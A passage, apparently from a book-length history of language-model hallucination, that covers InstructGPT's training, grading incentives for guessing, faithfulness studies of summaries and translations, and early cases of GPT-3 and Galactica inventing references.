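OpenAI had meanwhile applied reinforcement learning to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the result, InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers for roughly 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r that predicts these rankings:

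P(contractor prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT to write answers with high scores. Truth affected the score only to the extent that the contractors noticed it and cared about it. When they labeled the training data, their instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, though this order was reversed for the final evaluation.

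In that evaluation, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on closed-domain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These tasks, which accounted for 11.8% of the test prompts, call for answers based only on a supplied text, such as a summary of an article. A contractor can detect an invention in a summary by comparing it with the article, and can rank that summary lower. To detect an invented reference in an answer written from memory, the contractor would have to look it up. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often InstructGPT invented references, and that rate cannot be inferred from the fall from 41% to 21%. They say their tests capture only a small part of what truthfulness means.

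InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the other test of truthfulness, but the paper is inconsistent about how much better. Its introduction says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, while its results section calls the gains "small but significant". When the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" if they were uncertain, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at avoiding confident falsehoods. So the training did make it somewhat more likely to hold back.

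InstructGPT was not reliably cautious about the right questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories and that "some experts" believed a sock helped the brain out of its meditative state. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the needless hedging arose partly because they had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility. They chose these examples to illustrate mistakes, so the examples don't show how common such answers were. But they do show that the model had learned the wording of uncertainty without learning when to use it, and that it invented experts to support a claim.

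### OpenAI's three reasons

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, but added conversations to the example answers. Its post introducing the chatbot in November 2022 listed three reasons why plausible but wrong answers were hard to fix (OpenAI, 2022). VentureBeat quoted all three in full the following week, so OpenAI did not add them later.

OpenAI's first reason was that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The reward model predicts which answers people prefer, so if the people ranking the answers can't tell a real reference from an invented one, training favors neither. The second reason was that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The third, which was also Gao's argument, was that human-written answers mislead the model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, which differs from what the writer knows.

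OpenAI mentioned two other faults in the same post without connecting them to invented facts. ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly when the user rephrased the question, so its admissions of ignorance were unreliable. It was also wordy, which OpenAI explained by saying that the people who trained it preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. That preference would also favor an answer with a full list of references over an admission that it could not recall any.

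Researchers had already stated the goal that this training missed. A 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues included the principle that an honest assistant should express uncertainty when it doesn't know the answer, instead of hallucinating a wrong one. Wang and Chen (2022) presented this principle two weeks before the launch in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, a Princeton lecture on the InstructGPT paper.

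### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, adds an explanation based on how developers test their models. In its opening example, DeepSeek-V3 was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, the expected score of guessing is

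p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The expected score of abstaining is 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. The paper proposes telling the model in the question itself to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each error. The expected score of guessing then becomes

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75%, the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. The table shows the expected score of a guess under each rule, while abstaining always scores 0.

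| Chance that the guess is right | No deduction | Deduction of 1 | Deduction of 3 | Deduction of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |
| 33% | 0.33 | −0.34 | −1.68 | −5.70 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The 33% row corresponds to a five-field reference in which the model gets each field right with probability 0.8. A model should always write out such a reference if there is no deduction, but with any of the three deductions it should say that it can't recall the details.

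*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer containing a hallucination. A developer who wants high scores on these tests has a reason to favor models that guess. The paper argues that adding more tests for hallucination will not remove this incentive unless the main tests change.

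The other half of the paper concerns the prediction stage. It imagines a quiz in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors chosen at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. In simplified form, the result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of quiz statements misjudged) − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

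Here δ measures miscalibration. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a model with δ = 0 misjudged 40% of statements about birthdays, it would get at least 0.8 − 0.005, or about 79%, of birthdays wrong when it wrote its own answers. More generally, a calibrated model that cannot distinguish true statements of some kind from false ones will also generate false ones. Kalai and Vempala's 2023 bound is a special case of this result.

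### What was new in 2025

Much of the argument about grading was available by the end of 2022. Some school and university entrance exams had long deducted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. The 2025 paper says that hallucination researchers had already studied such penalties thoroughly, and that others had already noticed that right-or-wrong grading fails to measure hallucination. In 2021, TruthfulQA counted "I have no comment" as truthful, and it recorded informativeness separately because a model that always declined to answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

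As far as the researchers know, the paper was the first to link judging statements to generating them. It also extended the 2023 bound to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". Its main additions on grading were proposals to state the threshold in the question and to change established tests instead of creating special ones.

*Innovation*, a 2026 follow-up to the 2023 theorem, observes that a "fact" in that framework is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it writes something that is not in Wikipedia. A superstition that the documents repeat would therefore count as a fact, while an invented court case would not. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but its proofs assume training text without errors, and it mentions copied falsehoods only as an additional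 cause. Both theories thus apply more naturally to fabricated references than to the mistakes that TruthfulQA provokes.

The explanation based on grading has less evidence. The paper shows that guessing raises scores, but it does not compare models trained under different grading rules, so we can't tell from it how many hallucinations the tests account for. The explanation also may not apply to ChatGPT in 2022, because most of the ten tests appeared later and, according to the published account of InstructGPT's training, the reward came from contractors' rankings. Gao's argument and OpenAI's three reasons relate more directly to the training methods known from that period.

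## Invented content in summaries and translations, and the surveys that followed

Researchers first studied invented content closely in summaries, where it is easiest to check. Everything in a summary should come from the source article, so a rater can go through the summary phrase by phrase and mark whatever the article doesn't support.

Abstractive summarizers, which write new sentences, are more prone to invention than extractive ones, which copy whole sentences from the article and so stay largely faithful to it. *FEQA* (2020), a paper about checking summaries automatically, reports that factual errors became more frequent as the generated sentences shared less wording with the article.

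### The first counts

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) believed that their paper, *Faithful to the Original*, was the first to explore whether abstractive summaries are faithful. Their systems were trained on 3.8 million pairs of sentences and headlines to turn the opening sentence of a news story into a headline. The researchers read a standard neural network's summaries of 100 randomly chosen test sentences. They judged 68 faithful and 27 fake, and the other 5 were too incomplete to judge.

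In one source sentence, the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims was postponed after the United Nations refugee agency pulled out of a scheme to return refugees to their homes in northwest Bosnia. According to the network's summary, the Muslims were postponed and the agency pulled out of Bosnia. The network took every important word from the source but connected the words wrongly. Cao and colleagues noticed that it tended to treat whatever was near a verb as the verb's subject or object.

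They therefore also gave the network a list of short statements that a grammar-analysis program had extracted from the sentence, such as "repatriation was postponed friday". The number of fake summaries fell from 27 to 6. The sample is small and the researchers judged the summaries themselves, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

In 2019, Tobias Falke and colleagues examined three newer systems, which summarized whole news articles. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* reports their main finding, that even state-of-the-art systems invented content in 25% of their summaries.

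### Why the usual scores missed a wrong name

Researchers usually graded summaries with ROUGE, a score for the overlap between a system's summary and one that a person wrote. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the system's summary + words in the person's summary)

Suppose a person wrote "Judge Lopez fined the airline two million dollars on Monday". A system that writes "Judge Perez" and gets everything else right matches nine of the ten words and scores 0.9. The summary "On Monday, the carrier received a large penalty from Lopez" is faithful and also ten words long, but it matches only four words and scores 0.4. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighboring words, penalizes the wrong name only slightly more. The "Judge Perez" summary still matches seven of the nine pairs and scores 0.78.

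The false summary about Bosnia has nine words, and the real headline, "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed", has five. They share four words, so the ROUGE score is 8 ÷ 14 (twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words), or 0.57. The network's average on the whole test set was 0.34, so a developer who relied on ROUGE would have taken this summary for one of the network's better ones.

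Similar scores for translations also treat a wrong name as a single error among many correct words, however much it changes the meaning. Training on prediction has the same problem because it adds up penalties token by token. A reference with an invented page number therefore scores almost as well as a correct one on any of these measures.

### What human raters found in BBC summaries

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), from Google, was the most detailed study of the period. It used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with the one-sentence summary that the journalist wrote to introduce it. The researchers drew 500 articles that no system had trained on and collected five summaries of each, one from the journalist and four from different systems. Three trained raters read each of the 2,500 summaries beside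 its article, with strict instructions to ignore the quality of the writing, and marked every unsupported stretch of words as an intrinsic or an extrinsic hallucination.

Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses information from the article, and extrinsic if it adds information that the article does not contain. One of the articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and mentions Sadiq Khan as a likely Labour rival. One system's summary described Khan as a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not connect them in that way. Another summary referred to "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", where "Nigel" is extrinsic because the name does not appear in the article.

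*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* later counted only contradictions as intrinsic, so the two definitions can classify the same phrase differently. The article neither supports nor explicitly contradicts the claim that Khan was a former mayor, so the phrase could be extrinsic under the survey's definition. Counts of the two types from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

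The table shows the percentage of summaries in which all three raters marked at least one word. The last column gives the percentage that contained hallucinations but that all three raters judged true after consulting sources such as Wikipedia and Google.

| Who wrote the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
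| Convolutional network that uses the article's topics | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| Transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| Transformer that started from BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| BBC journalist | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | – |

(A transformer is the type of neural network on which GPT-3 and ChatGPT are also built.)

The systems' rates of unfaithful summaries are, if anything, too low, because a summary counted as faithful unless all three raters agreed on an error. The raters confirmed only 3% to 11% of the systems' unfaithful summaries as true, but these figures, in the last column, may also be too low, because they too required unanimity. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of the BERT-based system's hallucinations were erroneous, although in their table the raters did not confirm 89% of its unfaithful summaries as true.

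The bottom row is the most surprising, because the journalists' summaries contained unsupported material about as often as the systems' did. The journalists were not making things up, but their summary sentence, which comes before the article, often includes a first name, a date or a place that the article doesn't repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed these details were true and did not have them checked.

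The systems had trained on about 204,000 such pairs. In many of them, the correct output included a detail that was not in the input, such as a first name. The journalists knew these details, but a system that learned to imitate them learned to supply such details by guessing. Gao described this problem a year later in his post on imitation, and the XSum figures measure it under controlled conditions.

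Bad training data doesn't explain all the invented content. All four systems were trained on the same articles, but the one that started from BERT, which had already learned from a large body of other text, produced the most faithful summaries and the most additions that were true. It had apparently retained some background knowledge. A version of GPT trained on the same articles correctly dated the London election to 2016, though the article doesn't give the year. In the same sentence, it wrongly called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and said he was seeking to stand for Labour. Maynez and colleagues left the GPT system out of the human ratings because its ROUGE scores were poor.

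Scholars have not always reported these results accurately. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) cites the study for the claim that 64.1% of the BERT-based system's summaries contained hallucinations, but that figure covers only extrinsic hallucinations. The total is 73.1%. The cited paper is real and its authors are listed correctly, so a reader would have to find the table in the paper to notice the mistake.

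### Checkers based on entailment

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so several groups tried to build programs to replace them. The first kind used textual entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, so an article should entail any faithful summary of it. Researchers already had large collections of sentence pairs that people had labeled as entailment, contradiction or neither, and had trained programs to assign these labels.

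Falke and colleagues used such programs to choose among candidate summaries. *Falsesum* (2022) describes their test as having 107 documents, each with five candidates that a summarizer had found by beam search, and the checker had to rank a correct one first. Their second test used 373 sentences from news articles, each with one correct and one incorrect summary, and measured how often a checker preferred the correct one.

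Accounts of the results differ in emphasis. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) reports the conclusion that ready-made entailment programs do not transfer well to summaries. Maynez and colleagues cite the same work as finding that programs based on BERT substantially improved the choice of summaries. Both can be correct if the programs helped but still made many mistakes.

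The transfer is poor partly because the standard collections pair one sentence with another, while a summary has to be compared with a whole article. The hallucination survey reports that a later group identified the short texts in these collections as the main cause, and that another group got better results by splitting the article into sentences before applying the program.

Kryściński and colleagues made training data specifically for checking summaries. They took single sentences from news articles and altered them automatically, so that some still agreed with the article and others did not. Swapping one name for another, for example, makes a true sentence false without any human labeling. They trained BERT on these sentences to make a checker, FactCC. A variant also marks the words in the article that support a claim and the words in the summary that are wrong. They tested FactCC on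 1,431 pairs of articles and summary sentences generated by several neural summarizers.

The weakness of the method is that a checker learns to recognize only the errors its designers thought of. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey of such work, points out that simulating every type of inconsistency is hard. A summarizer that connects a verb with the wrong subject, as in the Bosnian example, may produce a sentence unlike any of the artificial errors.

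*Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) takes a different approach to that kind of mistake, using a program that tests each grammatical connection in a summary separately, such as the one between "postponed" and its subject. The program came close to human performance on the test with 373 sentences. However, the test is easy because the program only has to pick the better of two summaries, not judge whether a reader should believe a single one.

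Maynez and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well an entailment program agreed with their raters on individual summaries. A rank correlation is 0 if two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they put the summaries in the same order. The program's correlation with faithfulness was 0.43, which is moderate but clearly better than the 0.16 to 0.20 for the different versions of ROUGE. The program was also too lenient. It classified 41.8% of the BERT-based system's summaries as entailed by the articles, while the raters found only 26.9% of them faithful.

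The researchers then used the program to pick the best of the four systems' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9%, for the best single system, to 31.5%. Further training on the raters' judgments brought it to 31.7%. More than two thirds of the chosen summaries still contained something that was not in the article. Maynez and colleagues warn that a system could score well on such a check by copying the first sentence of every article, which the article always entails.

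### Checkers that ask questions

The second family of checkers uses one program to write questions that the summary answers and another to answer them from the article, then compares the two sets of answers. For the summary in which "Judge Perez" fined the airline, the question might be "Who fined the airline?" The answer is Perez in the summary and Lopez in the article, so the checker reports a mismatch. A correct rewording should pass because the answers stay the same.

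Two such checkers, QAGS and FEQA, appeared in the spring of 2020. According to the hallucination survey, both agreed with human judgments substantially better than earlier measures did. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) reports that QAGS, without special training data, also beat FactCC and two ready-made entailment programs on Falke and colleagues' 373 sentences.

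Maynez and colleagues tried the same idea on their BBC summaries and found almost no correlation with faithfulness (0.04). In one of their examples, a summary attributed the collapse of a South Yorkshire coal mine to the loss of a coal mine. The program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer was "coal" in both the summary and the article, so the method missed the error. In another, the program included a summary's invented detail about an actor in its question, and the answering program still produced a matching name.

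These failures all occur because a question tests only the word it asks for and presupposes most of the summary, so the checker can miss a false statement in the question itself. Maynez and colleagues' program also wrote only about one and a half questions per summary, which leaves many details untested. Each step can add errors, so the results depend heavily on the quality of the questions.

The test material probably explains much of the contrast with the good results for QAGS and FEQA. XSum summaries compress an entire article into one sentence and contain many details from outside it, while Falke and colleagues' summaries each restate a single sentence. By 2022, researchers thus had automatic checkers that worked on easy material but were unreliable on hard material, even though the correct answer was always in the source article.

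### Translations that lose contact with the source

Machine translation also provides a source text, but the inventions there can be much stranger. In 2018, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues showed in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* that translation systems sometimes produce output "completely untethered from the source material". They called such output hallucinations and described a method for provoking them. (Other researchers usually cite the paper as Lee et al. Google's website lists the authors alphabetically and gives a different conference from the one in later bibliographies, so two honest references to it can disagree on the first author and the venue.)

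The method starts with a sentence that the system translates reasonably well. The researchers insert one extra word, translate the sentence again and compare the two translations. If they have almost no words in common, the second translation counts as a hallucination. According to *Hallucination*, a blog post that explains the experiments, such insertions could make the basic system hallucinate on 73% of the sentences in a German–English test set. Beam search reduced this to 48%, and a small transformer hallucinated on about 15%.

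These percentages do not measure how often users received nonsense, because the researchers gave each sentence many chances to fail by trying many words in several positions. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) explains that hallucinations are much rarer in translation than in summarization and hard to observe with clean input, which is why researchers created artificial conditions. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the causes of hallucinations than about their frequency.

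Adding altered sentences to the training data helped a good deal, but mainly against the kinds of insertion used in training. Agarwal and colleagues did not establish why a single word could have such an effect. Three years later, in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) suggested that sentences were vulnerable because the system had memorized them.

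To test this, they trained ten translation models, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a collection of 160,000. For every pair, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not:

memorization = average quality with the pair in training − average quality without it

A high memorization value means that the models translate a sentence well only if it was in their training data. The researchers took the 100 pairs with the highest values and 100 random others, and put each of 30 common words in front of each source sentence. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorized sentences and in only 1 of the random ones. When they calculated memorization with two cruder measures of translation quality, the counts were 42 memorized sentences against 2 random ones, and 8 against 4.

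This result seems to conflict with the evidence that models reproduce the most frequently cited references most accurately, but "memorized" covers two different cases. The references that GPT-4.1 recalled almost word for word had presumably appeared hundreds of times in its training data. Raunak and colleagues' memorized sentences were oddities that the models could not have worked out from other examples, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", which corresponds to "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". A little-cited paper that a model happens to recall is more like these oddities, so a small change in the user's wording might stop the model from recalling it, but the translation experiments did not test that.

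Raunak and colleagues also examined the effect of wrong examples in the training data. They added 21,000 false pairs, about 12% of the total, in which the English sentence was unrelated to the German one. They then tried the models on 21 German sentences and read the translations.

| False pairs added to the training data | Result for the 21 test sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
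| Each German sentence with a different unrelated English one | 7 fluent but unrelated translations |
| 21 English sentences, each attached to 1,000 different German ones | 9 unrelated translations, 8 of them copied exactly from the training data |
| The 21 test sentences, each attached to 1,000 different English ones | 16 translations that repeat the same phrase |

In the third case, the 21 test sentences were not in the model's training data. The model translated a German remark about an unpleasant situation as a football player's statement about never having experienced such a victory. A few English sentences had appeared so often in training, paired with such varied input, that the model produced them when given unfamiliar material. Fabricated references may name prominent authors and journals for a similar reason, since those names also follow many different passages in the training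 text.

The test used so few sentences that the exact numbers mean little. The effects were also weaker in translation from English into German, where the 9 became 2 and the 16 became 10. The experiment is still valuable because the added pairs were the only difference between the models, so they must have caused the failures. The usual quality score hardly changed. On ordinary test sentences, the models with false pairs scored between 33.3 and 34.0, and the model without them scored 33.7.

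Invented content can also spread between models, because developers often use one translation model to generate training data for another. Using an approximate automatic detector, Raunak and colleagues found 41 suspicious pairs in their original collection and 120 in a version translated by a model trained on that collection. The number rose to 688 when the model was also trained on the repeated English sentences.

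### What the surveys covered

By early 2022, there was enough research on hallucination to warrant a general survey. Earlier surveys had each dealt with one task, such as summarization. The first version of *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, from February 2022, covered summarization, dialogue, question answering, translation, and the description of data such as sports results.

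The survey divides the causes of hallucination into those in the data and those in training and use. The main cause in the data is target text that contains information missing from its source, as in the BBC summaries. In WikiBio, which pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with the first sentence of each article, 62% of the sentences contain information that is not in the box. The survey also mentions duplicated passages in the training data, which models tend to repeat.

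The causes the survey lists in training and use include poor reading of the source, random choice of words, and exposure bias. Exposure bias arises because a model trains on correct text but continues its own text when it writes. It has not been trained to recover from its mistakes, so one error can lead to others, and the risk grows with the length of the output. The last cause is parametric knowledge, the survey's term for what a model has retained from training. Models sometimes rely on this knowledge over the text the user supplied.

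The remedies follow the same division. Researchers can write cleaner training examples, filter out those whose target goes beyond the source, or add information to the input. They can also change the network to follow the source more closely, make it plan the content before writing, reward faithful output, or run a second program to correct the finished text. The survey notes that most of this work dealt with intrinsic hallucinations, because extrinsic ones are harder to reduce, and that few methods addressed numbers.

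The survey's classification of hallucinations does not include invented references. The word "reference" appears throughout, but it means the human-written text with which researchers compare a system's output. The examples include a wrong approval date for an Ebola vaccine, a hotel in the wrong price range and a basketball team with the wrong record, but no invented paper, web address or court case. Karpathy's example of an invented web address was nearly seven years old by then, but researchers had since organized their work around tasks in which a source text was available, which did not include writing a bibliography.

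The survey comes closest to discussing fabricated references in its chapters on question answering and dialogue. It says that question answering had no standard definition of hallucination yet and no automatic measure of it. It also mentions recent attempts to have chatbots answer from what a large language model has retained, without any supplied documents. It says that studying extrinsic hallucination in that setting would be of great value but had hardly begun, and this was true of fabricated references.

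### From summaries to references written from memory

A reader in 2022 could have used some of this research to predict that a chatbot would invent references. The best evidence is the fact-check of the BBC summaries. When the systems added details that were not in the article, they had to take them from memory or guess, and the raters could confirm very few of the resulting summaries as true. The additions were fluent and on topic, and they were largely names, dates and similar specifics, which also make up a reference.

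The percentages in that study, such as the 73% rate for summaries, cannot be used to estimate what share of references would be false. The systems were far smaller than ChatGPT and had learned from journalists to add details, and the raters counted a whole summary as hallucinated because of a single word.

The basic definition does not carry over either, because it assumes there is a source text. A later version of the hallucination survey applies the definition strictly and counts a real telephone number that a model recites from its training data as a hallucination, because the number was not in the input. By the same rule, a correct reference written from memory would also be a hallucination. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations also loses its purpose, because everything in an answer written from memory comes from outside the input.

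Some of the causes of invented content in summaries and translations can also explain invented references. Exposure bias can, and so can training on answers whose writers knew more than the model. Misreading a source cannot when the model has no source. In a summary, parametric knowledge can add claims that the article doesn't support, so many remedies try to make the model ignore it in favor of the article. A model that writes references from memory has only parametric knowledge to draw on, so these remedies would help only if somebody first gave it documents, as retrieval systems do.

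Measurement also still relied on source texts. In 2022, OpenAI counted InstructGPT's inventions on tasks that came with a text to work from. An automatic checker for references would need a record to compare them with, and the fact-checking research that the survey describes mostly used Wikipedia, which the survey calls a small part of the world's knowledge. With a suitable catalogue, checking whether a paper exists should be simpler than deciding whether an article entails a summary, because the program only needs to look for a matching entry. The entailment checkers would be more useful for detecting misused references.

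## Invented references recorded and counted, from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

The evidence from before 2023 consists mainly of single cases that people noticed while trying out a model, although anyone can look up a list of references and count the invented ones. The only large count is in an appendix to a paper from Meta.

### A search engine built on GPT-3

On 19 July 2020, Twitter user paraschopra (2020) posted a video of a "search engine" built on GPT-3. For any question, the program returned an answer with a web address. The user called the results mind-blowingly good, and about 2,600 people joined a waiting list.

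The program used the same connection to GPT-3 that paraschopra had used the day before to simulate conversations with famous people. The thread mentions no database of web pages. If there was none, GPT-3 generated each address token by token, much as Karpathy's network had generated its nonexistent Yahoo address. Many of the addresses may still have worked. A Wikipedia article's address, for example, is a fixed opening followed by the article's title, so a model can often guess it.

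No one in the thread reported an invented address, but there is also no sign that anyone tested the addresses. paraschopra added the answer "I don't know" for absurd questions, which would not catch a false address given in reply to a sensible one. The demonstration shows that people were treating a language model as a search engine almost three years before Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, testified that he had done the same. It is not evidence that anyone had noticed the flaw.

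### The paper GPT-3 wrote about itself

In 2022, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Sweden who studies AI in psychiatry, told GPT-3 to write a 500-word academic thesis about itself, with scientific references and citations in the text. The result was impressive enough that Thunström and a colleague, Steinn Steingrimsson, had GPT-3 write a whole paper. They used its first, second or third attempt at each section and did not edit the text. They submitted the paper to a journal and posted it on the French preprint server HAL as *Can GPT-3 write an academic paper on itself, with minimal human input?* (2022).

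Thunström described the experiment in Scientific American's *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself*, but copies of the essay differ in how they describe the references. Slashdot's discussion page, *We Asked GPT-3 To Write an Academic Paper About Itself*, quoted the phrase "well-grounded references cited in the right places" on 30 June 2022, and The Independent's *Scientist makes AI write academic paper about itself* quotes it too. On the magazine's current page, the references are still described as being in the right places, but the word "well-grounded" is gone.

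The magazine gives no reason for the change. Other sentences differ too, and the current page gives the details of the September 2022 print issue, so the editors probably revised the whole essay for print. They may have cut the word because it was wrong or to save space.

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, reprinted the opening paragraph of a thesis written by GPT-3. The paragraph cites O'Reilly (2016) for the claim that some people have called GPT-3 a "game changer", and Lee (2016) for the claim that it has shown its potential to improve on existing methods in fields such as image recognition. GPT-3 did not exist in 2016, so nothing that O'Reilly or Lee published that year can support these claims. The references may also be fabricated, but a surname and a year are not enough to tell.

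The human authors did criticize the references, but apparently only because GPT-3 had supplied too few. A Slashdot reader quoted their conclusion in the preprint that the article "lacked depth, references and adequate self analysis". Thunström also explained in Scientific American that they had not needed accuracy, because they only wanted to find out whether GPT-3 could write such a paper.

Readers with technical knowledge could be just as easily impressed. One person on Slashdot called the paper's paragraph about GPT-3's settings "totally accurate". But the paragraph begins with the claim that the "presence penalty" stops GPT-3 from using words not in its training data. The setting actually discourages the model from repeating words it has already used in the text.

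The Algorithmic Bridge newsletter's writer had reason to be more suspicious. A month earlier, the newsletter had published an article on misinformation and revealed only at the end that GPT-3 had written most of it. GPT-3 had made up facts, citations and even human experts. The writer had set out to produce misinformation, but the newsletter pointed out that GPT-3 made the same mistakes for Thunström, who had not. By mid-2022, the newsletter had reported that GPT-3 invented citations, but it had not counted them.

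### Five references about sleep

Thunström's experiment inspired Thomas Basbøll, a writing coach, to try something similar in July 2022. He published the settings, every prompt and every output in *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?* (2022), and then checked the references.

Basbøll began with a title and the sentence "Matthew Walker is a prominent sleep researcher." GPT-3 continued with a summary of Walker's book *Why We Sleep*. Basbøll inserted "(2017)" after Walker's name, to suggest academic citation style, and added a sentence saying that scholars had recently criticized Walker's work. GPT-3 responded by citing a paper in *Science* by "Rosalind Doris and her colleagues" and quoting from it. After several more paragraphs, Basbøll typed "References" and, after a few attempts, got a list of five.

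| Reference in GPT-3's list | What Basbøll found |
|---|---|
| Doris et al., *Science*, 2018 | The author seems to be invented |
| Frank et al., *Sociological Methods & Research*, 2018 | No author who fits |
| Simons et al., *Psychological Science* 29(1), 2018 | D. Simons exists and writes about replication, but not in that issue |
| Walker, *Why We Sleep*, 2017 | Correct |
| Interview with Walker, *The Guardian*, 2018 | Incorrect, though the newspaper did interview Walker in 2017 |

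The digital object identifier in the Doris reference leads to an article in *Science*, but the article is a review of the book *Where the Animals Go*. A reader who checked only whether the link worked and led to the right journal would have accepted the reference.

GPT-3's essay already relied on the invented paper by Doris when Basbøll asked for the list of references, so the model had to produce a volume number for it. Kalai and Vempala describe this situation, in which an opening has no truthful continuation. GPT-3's answers were so consistent with the invention that when Basbøll asked who had written the essay, it answered "Rosalind Doris".

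An unlucky random choice of words is unlikely to explain the invented references, because Basbøll had set the program to write 18 continuations at each step and keep the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

Only one of the five references was correct, and Basbøll had helped GPT-3 produce it by supplying the year and later typing "Walker, M." to get it onto the list. Basbøll called the references "largely fictional, albeit strangely plausible". Five references from one essay are too few to establish a rate, but the check is complete, with a named model and published settings, and it was publicly available five months before the end of 2022.

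### How Galactica wrote citations

Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022, was a more ambitious attempt to get references from a language model. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe a model meant to replace search engines as the way to access scientific literature. They trained it on 106 billion tokens, 83% of which came from 48 million scientific papers and abstracts.

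They also replaced the usual number or surname in this text's citations with a special marker, the title of the cited paper, the first author's surname and a second marker. A researcher could then type a sentence, add the opening marker and let the model fill in the reference. For example, after a sentence about using the ResNet method, the correct completion is *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He.

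Taylor and colleagues tested this on three sets of citations. The first has 644 machine learning methods and datasets, and the model had to name the paper that introduced each one. The second has 110 concepts from other sciences, such as the Breit–Wigner distribution in physics. The third has 1,869 passages from papers that the model had not trained on, each cut off just before a citation.

For comparison, they ran the same tests with two search systems. One matched words in the query against an index of each paper's title, its abstract and passages that cite it. The other, Contriever, compares texts by meaning. They tested it as released and after further training on 10 million citations.

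| System | Machine learning | Other sciences | Citations in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Word search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Contriever, as released | 16.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
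| Contriever, trained further | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

The largest Galactica beat the best search system on every test, by a factor of more than four on the last one. Taylor and colleagues took this as evidence that language models could replace searching an index of stored documents.

But the table compares only the successes. A search system's wrong answers are still real papers, because they come from its index. Galactica gave a wrong answer in 48% of the machine learning cases and 63% of the cases in context, and each of these could be a real paper or an invented one. A researcher can tell from the abstract that a search result is irrelevant, but an invented title may look like exactly the right paper.

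### A count of invented papers

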